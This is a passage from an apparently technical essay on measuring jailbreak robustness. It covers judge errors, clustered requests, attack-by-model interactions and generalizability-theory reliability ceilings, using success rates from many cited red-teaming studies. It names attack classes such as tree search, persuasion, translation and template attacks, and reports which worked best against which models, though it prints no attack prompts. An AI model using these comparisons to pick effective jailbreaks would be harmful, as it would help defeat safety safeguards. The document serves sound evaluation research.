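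These counts depend heavily on how one measures similarity. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, combined the same two lists, removed near-duplicates by comparing the text character by character, and still had 876 of the 920 requests. For precision, though, what counts is how often similar requests have the same outcome. Statisticians express this as the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if requests in a group are no more alike in outcome than any others and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With groups of average size m, the number of independent requests that would give the same precision is roughly

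n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a ρ of only 0.1 would reduce AdvBench's 520 requests to the equivalent of about 150 independent requests. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, more simply counted each group of near-copies as one request. This reduced its 200 harmful requests to 162, so intervals that ignored the overlap would have been too narrow by a factor of 1.11.

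The same formula covers repeated responses to one request, with m as the number of responses. Suppose a tester sends 200 requests ten times each, the success rate is 10% and ρ is 0.6. Treating the 2,000 responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points, but the correct figure is 1.7. A single response per request would have given 2.1, so the extra 1,800 responses reduced the standard error by only 0.4 points. Sending 2,000 different requests once each would have reduced it to 0.7.

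Repeating requests is still useful when a model is inconsistent. Larsen sent the 876 requests, without any attack, to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's responses are. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests were unstable, meaning they received different verdicts at least once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Agreement fell from 98.7% at the lowest temperature to 90.3% at the highest. Much of the inconsistency came from borderline material. Of the 112 requests about copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking.

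Testers also need to report whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated.

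Standard errors that allow for such grouping are easy to calculate, and software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates them automatically. Many testers evidently don't use these standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### How far the judge moves the rate

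These calculations don't allow for mistakes by the judge, which can be larger than all the sampling errors combined. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each, and scored the results with three judges. The first counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model, Qwen3, that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. An attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the first judge, 62.7% according to the second and 2.7% according to the third. When the researchers read 50 of the responses, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, and so contained neither a refusal nor anything harmful.

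The three models ranked in the same order under every judge when success rates were averaged over all eight attacks, but within one attack type the order depended on the judge. The table shows the success rates for an automated search in which a second model keeps revising the prompt.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Trained classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
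| Qwen3 as judge | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 is the weakest of the three according to the classifier and the most robust according to the language model. A reader who saw only one row would miss this disagreement. Each procedure had its own way of picking one response from several candidates, so the judges did not always score the same response, which may explain part of the difference.

Some judges also give different verdicts on the same jailbreak. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four attacks on five open models and had the judge assess each successful jailbreak repeatedly. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. Under the ten-verdict rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%. The attacks ranked in the same order whether the rule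 required one verdict or ten. But the paper gives the number of requests as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another, and with only 10, one changed verdict would move a rate by 10 points. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removed the variation in this study, though its verdicts could still be consistently wrong.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will report a success on about 39.5% of requests over 50 independent attempts per request, even if the model never fails. In their test with 100 responses to each plain request, the Qwen3 judge counted a success on half the requests, the classifier on 80%, and the refusal-phrase judge on all of them. One of the researchers, reading informally, estimated the success rate at about 42%.

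### When a judge's errors cancel

A judge's sensitivity s is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity c is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is on average

s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

When the judge's sensitivity (s) and specificity (c) are the same for both models, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1. The gap shrinks, but the order stays correct as long as the judge is better than guessing. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, true rates of 10% and 15% are measured as 13.5% and 17.8%. The tester would need about 1,140 requests per model to tell the two apart, compared with 680 with a perfect judge.

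If the judge wrongly flags one model's harmless responses more often than the other's, the errors no longer cancel. Suppose it flags 10% of model A's harmless responses, perhaps because A explains its refusals at length, but only 5% of B's. A's measured rate rises to 18.0%, making A look slightly worse than B. False alarms have a large effect because most responses from a robust model are harmless. Testing more requests would only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking. For models that rarely fail, even a small difference in false-alarm rates matters. A 0.9-point difference would be enough to produce the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

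Judges' errors seem to vary by model. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses from 25 models, and the gap between the attack success rates the judges measured varied by up to 24% across models. They also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 requests. According to an automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the jailbreaks and Claude 78.9%, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). According to human reviewers, the figures were 92% and 90% (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had understated Claude's robustness by about 11 points and o1's by less than 5, which accounts for most of o1's apparent lead. Beyer and colleagues read some of these numbers off a chart, and they note that larger internal tests also supported the original study's conclusions.

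In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The labellers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases (22%). Four other judges, tested on a balanced subset, were right little more often than chance, and their accuracy depended on the pairing of attack and model. On plain requests, for example, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Combining judges did not solve the problem because they tended to make the same mistakes. The sample contained only flagged responses, so these judges would do much better on ordinary output, which is mostly plain refusals. But flagged responses are the ones counted as successes when calculating an attack's success rate.

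Testers can correct for a judge's errors if people label some of the responses. Rearranging the formula above gives an estimate of the true rate:

p = (measured rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to calculate confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in s and c. Including it can make the intervals very wide. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), some uncorrected 90% intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 repetitions, while some corrected ones contained it every time but were 76 to 96 points wide.

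Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends labelling responses from each model separately to estimate s and c. Applying one model's estimates to the rest saves effort, but in one case in Fiedler's tests with exam questions, the corrected comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. On biology questions, the same judge had an s + c − 1 of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's.

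Beyer and colleagues suggest checking around 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. That would catch a large bias in the judge. But if the judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless responses, the exact interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. That is much too wide to show that the judge treats two models equally when attack success rates on them differ by a point or two.

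## How much the order of models changes between attack types

Testers who use different attack types can rank the same models differently, even with unlimited requests and a perfect judge. Models A and B in this new example are again imaginary, and every success rate is exact.

| Model | Persuasion | Templates and encodings | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 18% |

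Templates and encodings succeed 10 points more often than persuasion against both models, so A's success rate stays 5 points lower than B's with either attack type. Automated search also succeeds more often than persuasion, but the increase is 25 points against A and only 8 against B, which makes B the more robust model under that attack. Statisticians call this an attack-by-model interaction, meaning the part of a success rate that remains after accounting for the model's overall robustness and the attack type's overall strength. The next section gives a formula for it.

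An interaction can change the gap between two models without reversing their order. If automated search had succeeded 60% of the time against B, the gap would have grown from 5 points to 30 and A would still be ahead. Whether a change in the gap counts as an interaction can also depend on the scale. If a weak attack succeeds 1% of the time against one model and 2% against another, and a strong attack succeeds 10% and 20% of the time, the gap in percentage points grows tenfold but the ratio stays the same. A reversal, however, counts as an interaction on any scale that keeps higher rates higher.

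Attack types can differ greatly in general strength. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with eleven attacks. Two categories of attack produced unsafe responses about a third of the time on average (35.7% and 32.8%), and four others did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. These differences don't distort a ranking as long as every model faces the same attacks. There are also signs that an attack's effect depends on the model. For the three smallest models, the rate of unsafe responses was about 21 percentage points higher under attack than when the same requests were made directly, but for three of the larger models it was lower. The judge may have contributed to this pattern, since it wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless responses when checked against human labels.

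### Three Anthropic models and the same 7,826 requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), shows how much the gaps between recent models can depend on the attack type. Franco tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. He used four attack types, but applied only tree search and one-shot persuasion to all three models. A third type, iterative refinement, covered 38 of the 55 request subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software bug stopped it.

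During each attack, a scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five language models, each from a different company, then judged every flagged response. Franco counted a response as a success only if at least four rated it harmful.

| Attack type | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| One-shot persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
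| Iterative refinement | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not run |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion pooled | 902 of 15,652 (5.76%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.72%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |

The three models rank in the same order under tree search and persuasion, the two attack types that all of them faced. Fable 5 is the most robust, followed by Opus 4.8 and then Fable 5.1. However, the attack success rates of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 differ by only 0.23 percentage points under tree search, or 18 successes, compared with 4.63 points under persuasion. The success rate is lower under persuasion than under tree search by 5.5 points for Opus 4.8 and 4.6 for Fable 5, but only 1.1 for Fable 5.1. Almost all of the pooled gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 therefore comes from persuasion. A reader who saw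 only the tree search results would probably have called those two models equally robust.

Within some categories of request, the order does reverse. These are the rates for the 747 requests that concern child safety:

| Attack type | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| One-shot persuasion | 2.9% | 0.1% | 4.6% |

Fable 5.1 is the most robust of the three models under tree search and the least robust under persuasion. With ten categories, some reversals will occur by chance, but the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is large. Tree search succeeded 76 times against Fable 5 and 41 times against Fable 5.1, while persuasion succeeded once against Fable 5 and 34 times against Fable 5.1.

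Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also swap places on roughly 990 requests about ethical and social harms. Iterative refinement succeeded on 6.4% of these against Opus 4.8 and 9.2% against Fable 5, but persuasion succeeded on 2.9% against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Fable 5. In cybersecurity, however, Opus 4.8 was by far the weakest under both shared attack types, with attack success rates of 11.4% and 7.0%, while the rates for the other two models never exceeded 1.2%.

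### How the AI4I order depends on what counts

Franco kept every judge's verdict and recalculated the pooled rates for each possible threshold.

| Judges who must find the response harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
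| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold. Opus 4.8 is the least robust at the two most lenient thresholds, and Fable 5.1 is the least robust at the other three. From the most lenient threshold to the strictest, the rate falls by 87% for Opus 4.8 but by only 59% for Fable 5.1, so the judges disagreed more about Opus 4.8's responses. The gap between these two models changes from 0.5 points in one direction to 2.7 points in the other, which contradicts Franco's argument that using the same judges for every model leaves the gaps between models intact.

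The scoring model matters too, because the judges saw only the attempts it flagged. Franco used a different scorer for tree search against Fable 5.1 than for the other tests. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the attempts it flagged, compared with 54.4% for tree search against Opus 4.8 and 59.9% against Fable 5. Fable 5.1's harmful responses may have been more clear-cut, as the judges also confirmed more of them under persuasion, where the scorer had not changed. But the new scorer may also have been more cautious and missed successes that the old one would have flagged. That possibility alone makes it hard to conclude anything from a difference of 0.23 points. Missed successes could also explain why Opus 4.8 looks worse at the most lenient threshold, where nearly every flagged attempt counts.

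Some attempts failed because the model returned nothing. On the two shared attack types, Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Franco also calculated the rates without the empty responses.

| Attack type, answered attempts only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

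The models stay in the same order, but Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.4 under tree search. Franco concludes that this smaller lead comes mostly from Fable 5 declining to reply, while the differences under persuasion reflect real robustness.

This conclusion is tentative because the models did not answer the same attempts. If Fable 5 returned nothing to the most blatant attempts, the ones it answered would be subtler and might succeed more often against any model. For someone worried about misuse, the original rates are the relevant ones, because an attacker who gets an empty response has failed.

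Franco's main caveat concerns the attacker. A language model wrote the attacks, and by the time Franco tested Fable 5.1, some months after the other two, a newer model had replaced it. Fable 5.1 may therefore look less robust partly because it faced a better attacker. Franco gives three reasons to doubt that this explains everything:

- A better attacker should raise success rates by similar amounts across attack types, but the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is much larger under persuasion.
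- A better attacker should not have halved the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests.
- The two attacking models are similar in size and come from the same series.

The first reason is the weakest. A more skilful attacking model could easily help an attack that gets one try more than it helps a search that can correct its mistakes. Franco accepts that the size of the difference is uncertain and defends only its direction. Running the newer attacking model against Fable 5 would settle this. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, because both faced the same attacking model.

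### Thirty attacks on ten older models

Two attack types are too few to show how common reversals are. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks against ten models, using the same judge for all of them. Newer models have long since overtaken some of those tested, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, so the results are evidence that the effect of an attack depends on the model, but they don't establish which model is most robust now. Three of the models show how much the spread across attacks can differ.

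| Model | Average over 30 attacks | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% (15 attacks) | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% (6 attacks) | 94% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-OSS-120B has by far the lowest average attack success rate, at 9.1%, and half the attacks never succeeded against it. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. Without those two, its average would be 5.0%. A tester who used only a few of the other 28 attacks would not have found this weakness.

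Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks into classes, and the stronger class depended on the model.

| Model | Sampling | Feedback-driven search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9% | 26.8% |

GPT-4 is slightly more robust than GPT-5.1 under sampling and much less robust under feedback-driven search. Feedback-driven search was the strongest class across all ten models, with an average success rate of 60.3%, but a tester who used only that class would have missed GPT-5.1's greater weakness to sampling. The researchers also classified the attacks by how they presented the request. The most effective form overall succeeded 65.2% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B.

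Success rates can also vary a lot within a class. The sampling class contains only five attacks, two of which are variants of the same method. Those two succeeded against GPT-5.1 94% and 90% of the time, so the other three must have averaged about 23.5%, which is lower than the figure for feedback-driven search. GPT-5.1 was therefore more vulnerable to one method than to sampling in general. A tester who used only one of the other sampling attacks could miss this weakness.

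AI agents rewrote the attacks from the original papers, and in a check against the published results, the success rates differed by 5.7 points on average. Each attack also kept its original budget, so the class averages mix attacks with small and large budgets. Both problems affect comparisons between attacks more than comparisons between models, because every model faced the same code and budgets.

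Reversals also appear between closely related models. Wei, Shang and Bai (2026), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, tested ten older models with four attacks and 500 samples per attack. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was more robust than the 70-billion version under three of the attacks, by 3 to 19 percentage points. The fourth attack succeeded 77% of the time against the smaller model and 1% against the larger. The larger model is therefore more robust by average attack success rate (28% compared with 39%), even though the smaller one did better against most of the attacks.

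*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an even sharper reversal between two models. One attack succeeded on 0.13% of single attempts against Llama 2 and 84.87% against Llama 3. Another succeeded on 85.67% against Llama 2 and 18.33% against Llama 3. Researchers usually develop attacks of this kind on one model and then try them on others, so a model may look weak partly because it resembles the one used to develop the attack.

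### Variation within one attack type

Testers also choose settings for each attack, such as which template to use and how many rounds to allow, and many papers report the success rate for only one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one iterative attack in nine configurations on 100 HarmBench requests. Its success rate ranged from 17% to 69% against Mistral-7B and from 28% to 75% against Qwen3-0.6B. Mistral was more robust than Qwen in every configuration, by 6 to 25 percentage points. But if one paper reported only the highest rate for Mistral and another only the lowest for Qwen, a reader comparing them would conclude that Mistral was far less robust.

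A second attack, which the researchers ran in 36 configurations, reversed the order. It succeeded 15.9% of the time on average against Mistral and 7.1% against Qwen. The size of the gap varied between configurations, but none did better against Qwen than against Mistral.

However, changing the configuration of the same attack could reverse the order of Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B. In the configurations that worked best overall, the attack succeeded 33% to 52% of the time against Qwen and 1% to 17% of the time against Llama. With a different value for one setting, it succeeded slightly more often against Llama (4% to 8%) than against Qwen (2% to 4%), but with only 100 requests, these smaller differences could be due to chance.

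Tuning an attack on one model can create a larger bias. The configuration that worked best against Mistral succeeded 81% of the time, but it succeeded only 1% of the time against Llama, where other configurations reached 17%. A tester who chose the configuration on Mistral and used it on both models would have greatly exaggerated Llama's robustness to that attack. The MLCommons benchmark has a milder version of this problem, because its developers chose configurations that worked well on three models and later ranked one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B. They acknowledge that this may have made Qwen look less robust than it is.

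Some of the interaction seems to come from chance events in training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 91 attack templates worked on small models from several training runs, which used the same data and differed only in their random seed. All the models were then given the same safety training before the attacks were tested. The best template against one model was also the best against a model from another run in only 27% of pairs. The figure was 67% for two copies from the same run, which differed only in the order of the examples in their later training.

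Large differences between templates were not always stable either. When one template did better than another by 10 to 20 points against one model, it did worse 25% of the time against a model from a different run, but only 2% of the time against a copy from the same run. Each template had just 5 to 24 prompts, so luck would produce some reversals, but the low rate for copies suggests that it explains few of them. Leads of more than 20 points still reversed 9% of the time between models from different runs.

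Chang and colleagues compared the order of attacks rather than the order of models, but both depend on how attacks and models interact. If one template works better than another against one model but worse against a second, the gap between the two models must depend on the template. The largest models in the study had only 1 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to models like GPT-5.1. But if larger models behave similarly, a developer could retrain a model with the same data and safety training and still end up with different weaknesses.

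### Gaps that hold across attacks

Some models differ so much in robustness that the choice of attack hardly affects their order. In the comparison by Fang and colleagues, every attack succeeded at least half the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, while 25 of the 30 succeeded less than 20% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B. Even the attack that reached 82% against GPT-OSS-120B reached 100% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore the weaker model under at least 26 of the 30 attacks, and almost any small selection of them would have shown this.

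The ten models in Wei and colleagues' results form 45 pairs. The table groups these pairs by the gap between the two models' average success rates and shows how many pairs in each group changed order at least once across the four attacks.

| Gap between the two averages | Pairs | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 10 | 9 |
| 10 to 30 points | 24 | 14 |
| Over 30 points | 11 | 1 |

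Many of the 24 reversals are small enough to be due to chance, but in 11 pairs each model was ahead by at least 10 points under some attack. In one of these pairs, Llama 2 7B was more robust than the first version of Mistral 7B by an average of 27.5 points, yet one attack's success rate was 26 points higher against Llama 2 7B. By contrast, Llama 2 70B was at least 20 points more robust than each of the four Mistral models under every attack.

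The table probably makes large gaps look more dependable than they are, because the averages and the reversals come from the same four attacks. A model that is 30 points ahead on average is very likely to be ahead under most of those four, but a fifth attack could still have reversed the order of some pairs with gaps that large.

In a much larger comparison, most models were also inconsistent and a few were consistent. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy. Jailbreak resistance varied more between categories than any other aspect did, with an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories. But Claude 4.5 scored 98.5 overall on jailbreak resistance, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5. Each overall score is the mean of three tests with a maximum of 100, so Claude must have scored at least 95.5 on every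 test and Qwen at least 98.5. GPT-4o averaged 51.4, so it must have scored 51.4 or less on at least one test, far below both. Claude and Qwen are only one point apart, however, so Claude could have scored higher than Qwen on one or even two of the three tests.

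## Why more requests cannot make up for few attack types

Once an attack is running, another thousand requests cost little more than computing time. A new attack type needs its own code, tuning and checks. Testers who want a more dependable ranking are therefore tempted to add requests, but this does little for a claim that one model is more robust in general. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

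1. Calling a model the most robust is a claim about more attacks than the ones in the test.
2. One model's lead over another varies from one attack type to the next.
3. Adding requests averages out the variation between requests, but not the variation between attack types.
4. The number of attack types therefore limits how well a test can support the claim, no matter how many requests it includes.

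*Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments in which researchers play recorded calls to primates, describes the same limit. Suppose researchers play 40 animals one recording of each of two kinds of call. They learn how the animals react to those two recordings, but not to the two kinds of call in general, because one recording may have some unusual feature. Testing 400 animals would not solve this problem, because the researchers need more recordings of each kind of call.

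### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. Coleman raised it in 1964, according to the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, and Herbert Clark made it famous in 1973 with his paper "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

Suppose psychologists want to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and time 100 people on 20 of each. The usual analysis treated the people as a sample from a population, but treated the 40 words as the whole language. Some of the nouns might happen to be easy. With enough people, the resulting difference would be statistically significant, but it could disappear with 40 other words. Clark wanted psychologists to use a test that treats both people and words as samples.

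In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to measure how often different tests find an effect that isn't there. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation between people or between words, but not both, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that the common practice of running one test of each kind still fails to keep false positives at the intended rate, and recommends a single analysis that includes both sources of variation.

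In a jailbreak test, the requests correspond to the people and the attack types to the words. Statisticians call a factor fixed if the tested examples are the only ones of interest. They call it random if the researcher treats the tested examples as a sample from a larger population and wants to generalise to all of it. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of reasoning, gives this definition of a random factor.

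The four attack types are fixed if a claim is about their average, and random if it is about the average over the population of attack types. In a different setting, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three ways of prompting a model as a random sample of the many that people commonly use.

### The reliability coefficient

To see how much the number of attack types matters, we can split a model's true success rate under one attack type into four parts:

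p(m, a) = μ + M(m) + A(a) + I(m, a)

Here μ is the average success rate over all models and attack types, M(m) is how far model m's average lies above or below μ, and A(a) is the same for attack type a. The attack-by-model interaction I(m, a) is what remains. It equals the success rate minus the model's average and the attack type's average, plus the overall average. In the example that opened the previous section, automated search succeeded 30% of the time against model A. Model A's average was 16.67%, automated search's was 24% and the overall average was 16.33%, so the interaction was 30 − 16.67 − 24 + 16.33, or about 5.7 percentage points.

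Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological and educational measurement, uses the variances of these parts to work out how dependable a set of scores is. If every model faces the same k attack types and the same n requests under each, the reliability coefficient is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction)/k + V(model–request)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

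- V(model) is the variance of M(m), the lasting differences between models that the ranking is supposed to show.
- V(interaction) is the variance of I(m, a). Averaging over k attack types divides it by k.
- V(model–request) reflects requests that are unusually effective against particular models under every attack type. Averaging over n requests divides it by n.
- V(rest) covers everything else, including the luck of a single response. The test has kn attempts per model, so this term shrinks fastest.

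The attack types' general strength and the requests' general difficulty don't appear, because they raise or lower every model's score equally.

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured averages and their true ones. As n grows, the last two terms in the denominator disappear, but the interaction term stays. The coefficient therefore can't exceed

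V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction)/k]

Suppose the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points and the interaction has a standard deviation of 10. The variances are then 25 and 100, and the ceiling is 25/(25 + 100/k). The table also uses plausible values for the other two terms, 100 for V(model–request) and 1,600 for V(rest).

| Attack types | 100 requests | 1,000 requests | Unlimited requests (ceiling) |
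|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With four attack types, increasing the number of requests from 100 to 1,000 raises the coefficient by only 0.04, and any number of requests beyond that adds less than 0.01. Sixteen attack types with 100 requests give a higher coefficient than four attack types with any number of requests.

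If the variation follows normal distributions, the coefficient also gives the chance that a test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. The chance is 75% at 0.5, 85% at 0.8 and 90% at 0.9, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies a common rule of thumb to language models: a minimum of 0.7 for decisions about groups and 0.8 for decisions about individuals. In the example, a test would need ten attack types to reach 0.7 and 16 to reach 0.8.

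Extra requests can make a ranking more misleading. Suppose two models have the same average attack success rate of 30% over all attack types, and the interaction again has a standard deviation of 10 points. A tester picks four attack types at random, sends each model 200 requests per attack type, and treats the 800 attempts per model as independent. The tester will find a significant difference about 55% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 2,000 requests per attack type, this rises to about 84%. By chance, one model will usually do a few points better than the other on the four attack types chosen, and extra requests shrink the standard error but not that gap.

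### How large the interaction is in practice

The standard deviations of 5 and 10 points are invented, but real data can give similar ones. In the eight-attack test by Nguyen and colleagues, with the trained classifier as the judge, the standard deviation is about 5.6 points for the differences between models and about 9.3 points for the interaction, after allowing for sampling error. The ceiling for four attack types would then be about 0.59. With the language model Qwen3 as the judge, the standard deviations are about 18 and 17 points, and the ceiling is 0.81. Three models are too few to estimate these quantities closely, but the comparison shows that even the ceiling can depend on the judge.

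The number of judges can also limit a ranking's accuracy. If a judge is harsher on some models than on others, the formula needs another term, the variance of that harshness divided by the number of judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on how large benchmarks should be when a language model does the scoring, points out that only more judges reduce this term, so the usual response to noisy results, running more items, doesn't help with it. A ranking with thousands of requests, four attack types and one judge therefore has two sources of error that more requests can't reduce.

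The ceiling also depends on which models are in the table, because V(model) measures how much they differ. If the true averages in the example had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 5, four attack types would have a ceiling of 0.94. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the ceiling would be 0.14, and reaching 0.8 would take 100 attack types. The same attacks can therefore easily separate a weak model from a robust one but be nearly useless for ranking the three best. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* reports a similar case in a different kind of test. A safety measure in it had a coefficient of only 0.60, although the raters agreed well enough, because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum.

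### Two ways to count the evidence on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1

In the AI4I study from the previous section, tree search and one-shot persuasion together succeeded on 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Whether this means Opus 4.8 is more robust depends on the unit of analysis.

If the unit of analysis is the attempt, each model has 15,652 observations. The gap between the two models is 2.43 percentage points with a standard error of 0.29, so it is about 8.4 standard errors from zero. If the models were equally robust, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a quadrillion tests.

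If each attack type counts as one observation, there are only two observations, a gap of 0.23 points under tree search and a gap of 4.63 points under persuasion. Their mean is still 2.43 points, but their standard deviation is 3.11. The standard error of the mean is therefore 3.11/√2, or 2.20, so the mean is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

With so few observations, the standard error is itself very uncertain. The t-test accounts for this through its degrees of freedom, which here are the number of attack types minus one. With two attack types, and so one degree of freedom, a t of 1.1 has a p-value of about 0.47, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about −26 to 30 points.

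| Unit of analysis | Observations | Standard error | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 15,652 per model | 0.29 points | z = 8.4 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Attack type | 2 | 2.20 points | t = 1.1 | 0.47 |

Both calculations are correct, but they address different questions. The first is about whether the gap would remain if someone ran the same two attacks on new requests of the same sort. It would, at least with the same judges and attacking models. The second is about whether the gap would remain on average over other attack types. The data aren't enough to tell, because the 15,652 attempts measure the gap very precisely for two attack types but provide no information about any others.

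With only two attack types, a t-test will almost always fail to find a significant difference between two models. Significance at the 5% level requires t to exceed 12.7, which means the larger of the two gaps between the models can be at most about 17% larger than the smaller. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 3.5 points under tree search and 2.6 under persuasion, which looks like a consistent lead, but the p-value is still about 0.10. A high p-value here mostly reflects how little two attack types can reveal about the rest.

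A reliability coefficient calculated from the same data is about 0.82 for the three Anthropic models and two attack types, but with only three models, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.995. The estimate is high mostly because Fable 5 did much better than the other two models.

### Evidence from agents and other safety tests

Two 2026 studies applied generalizability theory to large sets of results from AI models. Neither varied jailbreak types, so they can't be used to estimate the ceiling for any jailbreak ranking, but they show that such ceilings occur in practice.

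*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied leaderboards for AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that passes information to the model and turns its output into actions. Like an attack type, a scaffold can suit one model better than another. The main data covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, with 29,923 attempts at tasks such as fixing software, browsing websites and serving airline customers. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds.

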